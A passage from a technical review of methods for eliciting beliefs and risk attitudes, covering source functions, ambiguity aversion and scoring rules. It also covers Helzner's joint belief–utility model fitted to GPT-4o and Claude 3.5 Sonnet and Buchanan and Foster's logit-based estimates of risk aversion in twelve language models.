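Correcting reports with a response curve also requires a version of the transfer assumption, that people distort their reports about share prices exactly as they distort those about dice.

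Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, give evidence against assumptions of this kind. They group uncertain events by the mechanism that produces them, such as draws from one urn or movements of one stock index, and call each group a source. Ellsberg's two urns, which researchers have also tested on language models, are two sources. People treat the colours within each urn as equally likely but still prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix.

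In their model, a bet that pays x if E happens and a smaller amount y if it does not is worth

w_S(π) u(x) + (1 - w_S(π)) u(y)

where π is the credence in E and w_S is the source function, which turns a credence into a willingness to bet. Each source S can have its own function. Events with known chances form one source, whose function is written simply as w. Expected utility is the case where w_S(π) = π for every source.

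To find π, Abdellaoui and colleagues compare bets within one source. They divide the possible outcomes into two parts so that a person is equally happy to bet 1,000 on either. Each part has a probability of 0.5. Dividing each part in the same way gives events with a probability of 0.25, and so on. Attitudes to the source cancel out because both bets in each comparison depend on the same source.

Abdellaoui and colleagues ran one experiment with Ellsberg urns and another with uncertainties from daily life, and fitted the source functions without assuming a particular attitude. Attitudes varied widely between people, and between sources for the same person. The most common shape combines pessimism, which lowers the weight on good outcomes, with what they call likelihood insensitivity. People with this insensitivity react too little to differences between middling probabilities, so they give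 unlikely events too much weight and likely events too little. They conclude that no single index of ambiguity aversion (dislike of unknown odds) can cover every kind of event.

The effect also occurs outside artificial urns. In an experiment in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019), participants appeared to perceive almost as much ambiguity about a stock index and about what other participants would do as about an Ellsberg urn.

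Dividing outcomes in two works for a share price because it can end the year at many values. An election with two candidates has only two outcomes, so they can't be divided further. Comparing a bet on one candidate with a bet on the other shows only which one the person thinks is more likely to win.

### How ambiguity aversion looks like a low credence

The source functions show exactly what the response curve recovers. A report on the dice depends on w(p), and a report on an event depends on w_S(π). The analyst looks for the known chance p that would have produced the same report, which is the p where w(p) equals w_S(π). Outside the flat stretch, for a report above 50% the corrected credence is

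p = w⁻¹(w_S(π))

and it equals π only if w_S and w agree at that point. (For a report below 50%, the same formula applies to the chance that the event does not happen.)

The table shows how a hypothetical agent values a $100 ticket on E and what it reports under the quadratic rule. The agent has r = 0 and takes dice odds at face value, but is averse to unknown odds, with w_S(π) = π^1.5.

| True credence in E | Value of the $100 ticket | Report under the quadratic rule |
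|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $9 | 28% |
| 0.40 | $25 | 50% |
| 0.60 | $46 | 50% |
| 0.80 | $72 | 72% |

Neither method corrects any of these figures, because the lottery choices give an r of zero and the dice reports fall exactly on the diagonal. An analyst who sees the $46 valuation will conclude that the agent thinks E is less likely than not, although its credence is 0.60. Under the scoring rule, the error instead pulls reports toward 50%, so an analyst will overestimate the agent's credence in an unlikely event. This happens because a low report is a bet against E, and this agent is just as reluctant to bet against an event with unknown odds as to bet on it.

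Tickets on both E and not-E can again reveal the problem. At a credence of 0.60, this agent values the two tickets at $46 and $25, or only $71 together. Scoring-rule reports on both sides can't reveal it, because reporting 72% for E earns the same payments in every case as reporting 28% for not-E. An agent who makes its best report each time will therefore always give two numbers that sum to 100%.

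A finer test asks about two separate price bands and then about both together. If this agent's credence is 0.25 for each band, it reports 35% for each but 50% for the pair, not the 70% that the separate reports add up to. Ambiguity aversion could explain the violations of additivity that remained after the correction in the 2009 experiment, but so could noisy reports or inconsistent beliefs.

A language model might well treat the two kinds of question as different sources of uncertainty, because it may have learned in training to hedge about future events but to calculate confidently with dice. In that case, asking more dice questions would make the curve more precise without making the corrected credence more accurate.

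### Paying in chances of a prize

Another approach is to design the payment so that utility curvature has no effect. The score earns lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of money. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the principle using two rewards, with a proper scoring rule setting the probability of getting the larger one. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 75% gives a 93.75% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 43.75% chance if it does not.

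The overall chance of winning with a report of θ is

π(1 - (1-θ)²) + (1-π)(1 - θ²)

Because only two prizes are possible, expected utility is highest when the chance of winning is highest, whatever the shape of u. The best report is θ = π. The student with r = 0.5 who had a credence of 0.81 but reported 75% when paid in money would now report 81%. Reporting 75% would lower the chance of winning from 84.6% to 84.25%.

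Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, tested the idea with a quadratic rule and found evidence that paying in tickets makes subjects respond as if their utility were linear. They drew their subjects from the same population as an earlier study of theirs, in which the procedure had induced risk neutrality in a single choice with stated odds. They also show that, under conditions they call weak, some agents who do not follow expected utility will report truthfully.

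Other results are less encouraging. Sonnemans and Offerman were sceptical in 2001, citing a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink that suggested the procedure did not achieve its goal. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied the Binarized Scoring Rule, a widely used form of ticket payment, by asking people to report a probability they had been told. When the experimenters explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. If people combine the chances correctly, curvature cannot explain these errors, so some subjects must respond to the payments in a way the theory does not allow for.

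Ticket payment also doesn't remove the effect of ambiguity aversion on reports. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens, which appeals to anyone who dislikes depending on unknown odds.

Language models don't collect prizes of either kind, so it matters how people behave without incentives. Trautmann and van de Kuilen compared unpaid reports with five incentivised methods and found the unpaid reports just as accurate and additive, but the incentivised ones better predicted what the same people later did in the game. In a second experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, people on a flat fee put in as much effort as people paid by the quadratic rule, and their estimates were as good. Asking may therefore be enough to learn what an agent thinks, though bets are more useful for learning how it will act.

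### Estimating a distribution for π

All of these methods give an agent a single credence. In *Inferring Beliefs as Subjectively Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Andersen, Fountain and colleagues drop that restriction and treat π as a random coefficient, a quantity that can take a different value each time the agent chooses. The analyst picks a family of distributions f(π) and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of an observed choice becomes

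P(choice) = ∫ P(choice | π) f(π) dπ

A computer approximates the integral by averaging over many random draws of π. The lottery choices still supply r.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses a ticket that pays $100 if E occurs over a sure $50 in 80% of trials, and over a sure $70 in 20% of trials. If the agent makes no mistakes, its credence π in E exceeds 0.5 in 80% of trials and 0.7 in 20%, which fits a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12. But a fixed credence of 0.60 with a sensitivity λ of 14 predicts the same two percentages, so the event bets can hardly be used to distinguish a belief that varies between trials from mistakes in choosing.

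Lottery choices can separate noise from variation in π if λ is the same in both tasks. If an agent's lottery choices give a λ of 50, it would almost never refuse the ticket for $50 at a fixed credence of 0.60, so most of the variation must come from π. If they give a λ of 14, as the Florida students' did, noise explains all of the variation. This method relies on Helzner's stronger form of the transfer assumption, which the election data put in doubt.

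The meaning of the spread also depends on whose choices go into the estimate. In data pooled from many people, the spread includes disagreement between them. With a language model, a researcher can repeat one question word for word and then ask it in different words. Any extra variation in the answers to the reworded questions comes from the wording, which may have changed the model's credence, its risk attitude or both.

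## A joint model of belief and utility applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Economists designed the election study and the response curves for human subjects. In July 2026, Helzner published a joint model for language models and fitted part of it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

The paper's main aim is to measure λ, the sensitivity of an agent's choices to expected utility. Helzner wants a measure of decision-making that needs no answer key. For the insurance claims in this study, experts would have had to create a key by saying which claims they would pick, and their answers would have depended on who the experts were. Outcomes can't replace a key, because a sound decision can turn out badly. A high λ means that an agent's choices fit together as if they followed from one set of credences and utilities, whatever those are. But a model that measures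 λ has to allow for both credences and utilities being unknown, which brings back the problem of telling them apart.

### A model of event bets alone

In the simpler of Helzner's two models, an agent repeatedly picks one option from a short menu. Each option can lead to any of K consequences, but the agent is not given their probabilities. In the insurance task, the options are claims, and the consequences are that neither, one or both of two investigators agree that the claim warrants investigation. The model represents the agent's beliefs about option i as credences, π_i1 to π_iK, that sum to one.

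The model does not estimate each credence separately. A list of D numbers, w_i, describes option i, and a table of weights β converts the description into credences:

π_ik = exp(β_k · w_i) / Σ_m exp(β_m · w_i)

where β_k is the row of weights for consequence k. If one of the numbers records how suspicious a claim looks, a large weight on it in the row for "both agree" raises the credence in that outcome for every suspicious claim.

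The expected utility of the option is

η_i = Σ_k π_ik u_k

with u_1 = 0 for the worst consequence and u_K = 1 for the best. There is no curvature parameter r, because the consequences need not be sums of money. Each consequence between the worst and the best has a utility of its own, which the model estimates. The softmax rule then turns the expected utilities of the options on the menu into choice probabilities, with sensitivity λ.

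Credences and utilities affect a choice only through η_i, so agents with different beliefs can behave alike. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 in the three outcomes for a claim, and gives the middle outcome a utility of 0.6. The claim's expected utility is 0.68. A second agent has credences of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62, and gives the middle outcome a utility of 0.2. The claim's expected utility is again 0.68.

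### Adding lotteries with stated probabilities

The extended model adds menus of lotteries over the same K consequences. The question states the probabilities p_s1 to p_sK of lottery s, so its expected utility is

η_s = Σ_k p_sk u_k

The weights β do not appear in this formula, so lottery choices provide evidence about the utilities that does not depend on the agent's credences, as in the election study. The log-likelihood again adds the terms for the two kinds of choice, and both use the same utilities and λ. Helzner justifies the shared λ by treating it as one trait, the care with which an agent acts on differences in expected utility. This trait should not depend on whether a question states the odds.

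### What unlimited data would determine

The paper proves what each kind of choice can identify. When the expected utilities are known, a single menu whose options differ in expected utility is enough to identify λ, because the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are λ(η_i - η_j). Otherwise, the choices determine only the product of λ and the difference in expected utility.

Lottery choices can separate λ from the utilities. Suppose there are three consequences. If an agent chooses between the best for sure and the worst for sure, the log-odds of choosing the best are λ. If it chooses between the middle consequence for sure and an even chance of the best or the worst, the log-odds of choosing the middle one are λ(u_2 - 0.5). Log-odds of 10 in the first choice and 2 in the second mean that λ = 10 and u_2 = 0.7. In general, a researcher needs at least K lotteries whose probabilities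 differ in enough directions, and menus that link them. The choices then identify λ and every utility.

Credences are harder to identify. Even with λ and the utilities fixed, each option gives only one number, its expected utility, while three consequences leave two credences free. The weights β can make up for this by linking the options to each other, but only if the design includes enough comparisons. β has (K-1)D free weights, because adding the same numbers to every row changes nothing. R distinct options give at most R-1 independent differences in expected utility, which Helzner calls contrasts. If there are more free weights than contrasts, some changes in β leave every choice probability unchanged, and no amount of data can reveal them.

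Having enough contrasts is necessary but not sufficient, because some may duplicate others. The full condition is that the rank of a matrix, meaning the number of independent directions in β that affect the contrasts, equals the number of free weights. The simulation, with K = 3, D = 5 and R = 15, has 10 free weights and up to 14 contrasts. Helzner computed the rank at 20 randomly drawn values of β and found 10 each time, so event bets can in principle identify the weights at those values, at least locally.

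### One hundred simulated agents

Even an identified parameter can be hard to estimate from the amount of data a researcher can collect. To see how much the lottery choices help, Helzner simulated 100 agents, each with its own randomly drawn λ, weights and utilities, and generated 50 event bets and 50 lottery choices for each. Helzner then fit the models to parts of this data and compared the estimates with the true values.

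Increasing the number of event bets from 25 to 50 cut the error in λ by 27%, with a 90% interval from 15% to 39%. Replacing half of the 50 event bets with lottery choices did not detectably improve the estimate of λ. The error was 8% larger, with an interval from 22% larger to 7% smaller.

For the utilities, the same replacement narrowed the intervals by about 0.8% and left the error unchanged. The narrowing is statistically clear, since it appeared in 72 of the 100 simulations, but it is far too small to matter. Although the lottery choices make utilities identifiable in theory, they barely improved the utility estimates in this design.

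Simulation-based calibration, a standard check on Bayesian models, did not reveal the problem. Bayesian estimation starts from a prior distribution for each parameter and uses the data to narrow it. The check draws true values from the prior, simulates data from them, and tests whether the resulting intervals contain the true values as often as they should. Both models passed for every parameter. But an interval that barely narrows from the prior also contains the true value as often as it should, so a model can pass even if the data have not separated credence from utility. Researchers also need to look at how much the intervals have narrowed.

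### Why the lottery choices added so little

The following calculation is not Helzner's. It goes back to the choice between $25 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, with utility scaled so that $0 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1. The log-odds of taking the sure money are

λ (0.25^(1-r) - 0.5)

At r = 0.5 the agent is indifferent. Raising r slightly changes the log-odds at a rate of λ × ln(4) × 0.5, or 0.69λ. The information in one choice is that rate squared, times P(1-P), where P is the probability of taking the sure money, here 0.5. If λ is known, the standard error of r after n choices is therefore

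1 / √(n × 0.25 × (0.69λ)²) = 2.89 / (λ√n)

The table applies this to 25 choices and gives the resulting error in the credence for the $40 ticket, which is 0.58 times the error in r.

| λ | Standard error of r, 25 choices | Resulting error in π for the $40 ticket | Choices needed for an error of 0.02 in π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 280 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 36 |
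| 20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 18 |

The number of lottery choices needed to correct a credence falls with the square of λ, so 25 choices are enough at λ = 20 but barely help at λ = 1.

Helzner's simulated agents were mostly near the top of this table. The prior for λ had a median of 1, with 90% of the agents between 0.19 and 5.18. Given a choice between the best consequence for sure and the worst one for sure, an agent with λ = 1 takes the worst one 27% of the time, and half of the simulated agents were at least that likely to take it.

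The lotteries were also too similar. With three consequences, the only unknown utility is u_2, and a menu provides evidence about it only if the lotteries offer the middle consequence with different probabilities. The figures in the paper imply that the probability of any one consequence typically differed by about 20 percentage points between the first lottery and the others. At λ = 1, a gap of that size gives u_2 a standard error of about 2 after 25 choices, even though u_2 must lie between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior on u_2, this evidence narrows the interval by about 1%, close to the 0.8% in the simulation.

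The simulation is therefore a poor guide to what lottery choices would add for a language model, which may be far more consistent than these agents. Helzner suggests better lotteries, such as a choice between getting the middle consequence for sure and an even chance of the best or worst one, but notes that they help less when λ is small.

A high λ causes a different problem because a consistent agent's choices reveal little about r unless the two options are nearly equal in value. If the agent in the table had r = 0.2, it would take the gamble 97% of the time at λ = 20, and the standard error of r would be 0.12 instead of 0.03. A researcher who doesn't know r in advance should therefore vary the sure amount, as a price list does.

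### Insurance claims and urns

Both language models were given the same two tasks. One used 30 insurance claims with the three consequences described above. The other used 30 Ellsberg-style urn gambles with payouts of $0, $1, $2 or $3. Some urns had a known mix, and others were moderately or highly ambiguous.

The language model first wrote a short assessment of each claim or gamble. A separate OpenAI model converted each assessment into a long list of numbers, which a standard statistical method reduced to 32. The language model then picked one option from a menu of two to four assessed options. Helzner used 100 menus per task and presented each in three different orders, because the position of an option had affected the choice in earlier trials. This gave 300 choices per condition.

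The conditions differed in sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. GPT-4o ran at five temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and Claude at five from 0 to 1, the highest that Anthropic allows.

An agent facing these menus would choose almost at random under the simulation's prior for λ. Helzner therefore raised the prior's median to about 20 for the claims and 33 for the urns, so that a typical agent would pick the option with the highest expected utility a little over three-quarters of the time.

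The table shows how λ changed with temperature. A slope of -25 means that λ falls by 25 when the temperature rises by 1.

| Model and task | Slope of λ | 90% interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | -24.6 | -52.4 to -6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | -38.4 | -72.1 to -10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | -2.9 | -42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
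| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | -15.0 | -52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's choices became less consistent at higher temperatures in both tasks. On the urns, its estimated λ fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If one option's utility were higher than the other's by 2% of the utility range, GPT-4o would choose it 90% of the time with a λ of 110 and 74% of the time with a λ of 52.

λ falls less with temperature than random sampling alone would predict. If the model picked an option by sampling a single token whose score was proportional to expected utility, λ would be inversely proportional to temperature and would fall to a fifth between temperatures 0.3 and 1.5. The estimate only halved, from 107 to 52. Random sampling also can't explain why λ is finite at temperature 0, where a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. Much of what the softmax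 rule treats as noise may therefore be systematic, such as a preference for the option at the top of the menu.

### Why the Claude results are inconclusive

Claude's estimates showed no clear trend. On the insurance claims, λ was 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as the temperature rose. The study could not have detected a moderate effect, so temperature may still affect Claude.

The slope for Claude's insurance choices has a standard deviation of about 22. For the slope to be negative with 95% probability, the estimate would have to be 1.645 standard deviations below zero, or about -36. Over Claude's whole temperature range, a slope that steep would lower λ by half its average value. Helzner confirmed the figure with two other methods. A slope like GPT-4o's, at -24.6, would have gone undetected.

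Helzner did not repeat this calculation for the urns, but the interval in the table gives a rough estimate. Half the interval's width is 36, so a slope as steep as GPT-4o's -38.4 on the same task would only just have been detectable.

Comparing the two models directly on the claims also gives only weak evidence of a difference. The probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's is 0.82, with or without GPT-4o's highest temperature. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since a temperature of 1 may not mean the same thing for two companies' models. Helzner therefore concludes only that λ can be compared within one design, and does not rank GPT-4o as more rational than Claude.

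### No credences, and a λ that depends on the prior

The application fitted only the model without lotteries, so it has no independent evidence about utilities and cannot correct credences for risk attitude. The design could not have identified credences anyway, because describing each option with 32 numbers gives 64 free weights for the insurance claims and 96 for the urns, while each task has only 29 contrasts. The paper reports no credence for any claim or urn, and collecting more choices of the same kind would not make it possible to estimate one.

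Helzner acknowledges this limitation but argues that it doesn't affect λ, because simulations recovered λ well even when they did not recover the credences well. But having too many weights also weakens the estimate of λ. With 32 numbers for each of only 30 options, β can give every option any expected utility between 0 and 1. For example, a λ of 50 with expected utilities from 0.2 to 0.8 gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a λ of 100 with those utilities squeezed into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. The choices therefore show only that λ must exceed the largest gap in log-odds, and every value above that fits them equally well.

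The prior on β selects a value above the limit. It makes gaps of about 0.18 to 0.20 typical within an insurance menu, so the fitted λ is roughly the value at which gaps of that size produce the observed choices. Simulations cannot reveal this dependence if they draw the true β from the same prior, as Helzner's do. The paper also refits all the data under three other priors on λ and finds the same pattern of slopes, but those refits leave the prior on β unchanged.

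The decline in GPT-4o's λ is still informative because every temperature used the same claims and priors. A lower λ means GPT-4o's choices fit any fixed ranking of the 30 options less closely. But the steps before the choice may also contribute to the decline. GPT-4o wrote new assessments at each temperature, so the descriptions changed along with the choices, and λ reflects both.

In this model too, ambiguity aversion can look like a low credence. The urns with a known mix could have helped, since their probabilities could have been entered directly as lotteries. But the model estimated credences for those urns from GPT-4o's and Claude's written assessments, just as it did for the ambiguous urns.

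### Testing the assumption of one λ

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity: Risky Alternatives Extension*, a report from Helzner's project, combines GPT-4o's 300 insurance choices at each temperature with about 300 choices among lotteries over the same three outcomes. One lottery, for example, has a stated 90% chance that neither investigator agrees and a 5% chance of each of the other outcomes.

The report fits three models. The first uses the same λ for both tasks, the second uses a separate λ for each, and the third sets the lottery λ to a fixed multiple of the event λ. With separate values, λ at temperature 0 is about 70 for the event bets and 41 for the lotteries. The estimated ratio of the lottery λ to the event λ is between 0.71 and 0.94, depending on temperature, though at some temperatures its 90% interval includes 1.

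The model with one λ also fits the lottery choices poorly. In 71% to 96% of simulations from the fitted model, depending on temperature, the most probable lottery was chosen at least as often as in GPT-4o's real choices. The shared λ therefore makes GPT-4o look more consistent with lotteries than it was. A caption in the report suggests that the shared λ is too low for the lotteries, but that would contradict the report's separate estimates of λ. Giving the lotteries their own λ removes the misfit.

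These results seem to count against the assumption of one λ. They are also the opposite of the election study's, where the students' reports were noisier than their lottery choices. But only the lottery figure of 41 is based on stated probabilities. The event figure of 70 depends on the prior for β, as before, because the lotteries fix the utilities but not the credences. If λ were 41 in both tasks, expected utilities spread 1.7 times as widely would predict the same insurance choices, provided they still fit between 0 and 1. Taking the ratio of the two figures does not remove this problem, since only the event figure depends on β.

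*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* raises the related possibility that the fitted weights sharpen the credences in a way that favours the event bets. It also suggests that GPT-4o may handle numerical probabilities less well than verbal descriptions, or that many of the lotteries were nearly equal in value. It cautions that all these explanations were proposed after seeing the data. The comparison therefore does not settle whether it is fair to assume a single λ.

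A better test would put event bets and lotteries on the same menu. Suppose an agent chooses between one event bet and each of a series of lotteries with different expected utilities. The log-odds of taking the bet are λ(η_i - η_s), so the rate at which they fall as η_s rises gives λ for choices that involve an event bet. The lotteries provide the scale, and the prior on β no longer matters.

A separate experiment raises doubts about whether λ measures how carefully a model acts on expected utility. In a companion report, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), subtitled *EU-Prompt Variation*, the prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to maximise expected utility. The instruction did not raise the estimated λ, and most of the estimates were lower than before, although the evidence is not conclusive. If λ measured this kind of care, one would expect the instruction to raise it. But GPT-4o may already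 have been trying to maximise expected utility, or most of the misfit may come from sources the instruction cannot affect.

### The companion study and newer models

Helzner plans a larger study of several language models and prompts. *Hierarchical Prior Predictive Analysis* (2026) prepares for it with a six-by-three design, fitting all 18 conditions in one model so that data from each can inform the estimates for the others. The study had produced no real data as of May 2026, and the July paper still describes it as planned. The study's first stage uses only event bets, so it should allow better comparisons of λ between models but will not recover corrected credences. A second stage may add lotteries.

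The project's index, *SEU Sensitivity* (Helzner, 2026), lists only one application with lottery choices, the one on GPT-4o, so the project had not applied the two-part model to any newer language model by then. This is a large gap because language models have changed a lot since 2024, and how consistently they choose determines how many choices a researcher needs.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a language model's preferences in repeated games together with parameters for how the model turns those preferences into actions, such as how heavily it discounts later rounds. Like the joint fit in the election study, this carries uncertainty about one set of parameters over to the other. But the method assumes a policy for the other player instead of estimating the model's beliefs about what that player will do.

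In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a language model for its probabilities and then use its choices to infer how much weight it gives each kind of error. This is the reverse of using lotteries to fix the utilities and then inferring the credences. If the model's stated probabilities differ from the ones it acts on, the estimated weights will be wrong.

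### One credence per event

A researcher who wants credences can simplify Helzner's design by dropping the descriptions and the weights β and giving each event e a single unknown credence π_e. The agent chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if e happens and a sure amount c. The log-odds take the same form as for the ticket on E, with π_e in place of π.

With 30 events, the model has 32 unknowns, which are r, λ and one credence π_e for each event. The lottery choices determine r and λ, and each event's bets determine its π_e. Each additional event adds one unknown, but it also adds its own set of bets to the data.

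This design avoids the problems of the insurance task in two ways. First, each ticket has only two possible prizes, so its expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the credence. In the insurance task, a claim's expected utility combines credences in three outcomes, and the researcher cannot change what those outcomes are worth. A ticket that pays only if both investigators agree would isolate the credence in one of those outcomes. Second, the sure amounts fix the utility scale. Once r is known, so is the utility of $40, and smaller gaps in expected utility can no longer offset a larger λ. By varying c, the researcher can estimate π_e from the point where the agent switches and λ from how sharply it switches, then compare that λ with the one from the lotteries.

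The earlier calculation extends to this design. The standard error of π_e from n event bets is 2/(λ√n) if the sure amounts are close to the point of indifference and the other parameters are known. Suppose GPT-4o's lottery λ of 41 also applied to money bets. For the $40 ticket, 25 event bets would contribute an error of 0.010 and 25 lottery choices an error of 0.008, for a combined error of about 0.013. At λ = 14 the combined error is 0.04, and at λ = 1 it is 0.52, which is too large to determine the credence. These are best cases, since a real experiment must first find the point of indifference and must also estimate λ.

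At low temperatures, the researcher should vary the sure amount across these choices instead of repeating one question, because the model mostly gives the same answer to a repeated prompt. The formula treats every choice as an independent draw, so 25 copies of one answer would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

The main advantage of Helzner's weights is that they can predict credences for new events from their descriptions. If each event has its own separate credence instead, bets on one event can't be used to predict the credence for another. A researcher who needs such predictions could keep the weights but describe each option with fewer numbers. With 30 options, the number of contrasts allows at most 14 numbers per option for three consequences and 9 for four. Bets on more options would raise both limits.

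Neither version tests the transfer assumption, and the error of 0.013 depends on it. If r were 0.5 for the lotteries but 0.3 for the bets on events, the corrected credence for the $40 ticket would be wrong by 0.11, about eight times as much.

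## Risk aversion in twelve models, measured from token scores and sampled choices

Correcting the value of the $40 ticket requires an estimate of r, and only lottery choices can provide one that does not depend on beliefs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures risk attitude in twelve language models, using questions that state the risks of each choice. The models never bet on events of unknown probability, so the study does not estimate their credences. For seven of the models, it uses the internal scores that produce the choices, which Helzner's study of GPT-4o and Claude could not use.

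### From token scores to utility gaps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. When a question asks for a one-letter answer, the odds of A against B are

P(A)/P(B) = exp((s_A - s_B)/τ)

where s_A and s_B are the scores and τ is the sampling temperature. This has the same form as the softmax rule for a noisy chooser. Economists call it a random utility model: the agent adds a random shock to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution scaled by τ.

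Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its scores. A single run then gives the exact log-odds of A over B, which a researcher who sees only choices would have to estimate from many repetitions.

The proof holds for any question with lettered answers, including one about which of two animals is a mammal, so it does not show that the scores are utilities. That takes a further assumption:

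s_i = κV_i + ζ

Here V_i is the utility of option i, and ζ is a term shared by all the options in a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. The scale κ converts utility into score, and Buchanan and Foster assume it is the same in every prompt. The ratio κ/τ corresponds to the sensitivity λ.

### The portfolio task and its two estimators

Each question offers two annual portfolios and asks for the preferred one. It gives each portfolio's expected return μ, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation σ, from 10% to 55%, which measures how far the return typically strays from its average. Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of x percent has utility x - βx², so a portfolio is worth

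V = μ - βR, with R = σ² + μ²

A positive β means risk aversion. Suppose A has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and B has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. R is 261 for A and 1,000 for B, so B is better if 4 - 739β is positive, which means β is below 0.0054.

For the open models, the researchers put 680 pairs of portfolios to each model in both orders. Half the difference between the two score gaps removes any advantage that a position has in both orders. They then regress the result on the differences in μ and R:

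Δz = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

The first slope is κ, and β is -θ₂/θ₁.

The companies behind the other five models do not show users the full scores. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each of these models about 400 pairs, again in both orders, with 20 draws per question at a temperature of 1. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices, with an intercept for a general preference for A. The ratio of the regression's slopes again gives β, and temperature cancels out of it.

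### Does the scale stay constant?

The researchers chose the 680 pairs for their unusually large differences in return and risk, which give the most precise slopes. As a check, they drew another 680 pairs at random from the same grid. κ rose in all seven open models, by 7% in Llama 3.1 (8B) and by 25% to 47% in the others. A constant scale should not depend on the choice of pairs. The score gap may grow less than proportionally with the utility gap, which would make κ smaller for pairs with larger differences.

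β changed by no more than 12%, because a change of scale affects both slopes in much the same way. The point of indifference is safer still, since a utility gap of zero gives a score gap of zero at any κ. The scores are therefore better evidence of where a model switches from one portfolio to the other than of how strongly it prefers one.

### The estimates

The table gives the estimates for the main wording, with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows the lowest and highest β when Buchanan and Foster gave the open models the same pairs in three wordings: the main one, a compact list, and a version with neutral synonyms.

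| Model | κ | β | β across three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 (0.004) | 0.0031 (0.0001) | 0.0031 to 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 (0.006) | 0.0033 (under 0.0001) | 0.0021 to 0.0039 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 (0.008) | 0.0045 (under 0.0001) | 0.0044 to 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 (0.002) | 0.0048 (under 0.0001) | 0.0032 to 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 (0.006) | 0.0079 (0.0001) | 0.0051 to 0.0079 |
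| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.0091 (0.0004) | 0.0002 to 0.0091 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 (0.004) | 0.0114 (0.0003) | 0.0043 to 0.0114 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 (0.006) | 0.004 (under 0.001) | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 (0.058) | 0.004 (under 0.001) | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 (0.192) | 0.004 (under 0.001) | not tested |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 (0.006) | 0.005 (under 0.001) | not tested |
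| GPT-4o | 0.381 (0.046) | 0.007 (under 0.001) | not tested |

All twelve models are risk averse under the main wording, and the highest β is almost four times the lowest. In the example above, the fitted model predicts that Qwen 3 (14B) takes the riskier portfolio 73% of the time and Gemma 2 takes it 39% of the time. Llama 3.1 (8B) has a higher β than Gemma 2, but its predicted rate is 47% because its κ is so small that its choices are close to random.

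These values of β cannot replace r in the ticket equation. If the portfolio is the agent's entire wealth, relative risk aversion at a return of zero is 200β, or between 0.6 and 2.3 for the twelve models. If the portfolio is half of the agent's wealth, those figures double, and nothing in the question indicates which applies. Quadratic utility also peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then falls. For Ministral the peak is at 44%, so its fitted utility is higher at a return of 44% than at 60%, and the riskier portfolios in the task could easily return that much.

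### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether each model's choices could come from one stable utility function. Each test gives an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means full consistency.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal chances | 0.000 to 0.836 |
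| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence | Keeps the odds of A against B when a worse third option appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models handle return and risk coherently. Their failures come from features of the question that should not matter.

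For identical portfolios, the index of 0.001 for Qwen 3 (14B) corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of one position. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text says the bias has no economic consequence because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. When one portfolio had both more return and less risk, the open models always chose it. They picked the same position in both orders in 14% of pairs where more return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs where the two portfolios were about equally good. Only these last two kinds of pair reveal a risk attitude, so a choice battery that shows each pair in only one order will partly measure a preference for the first option.

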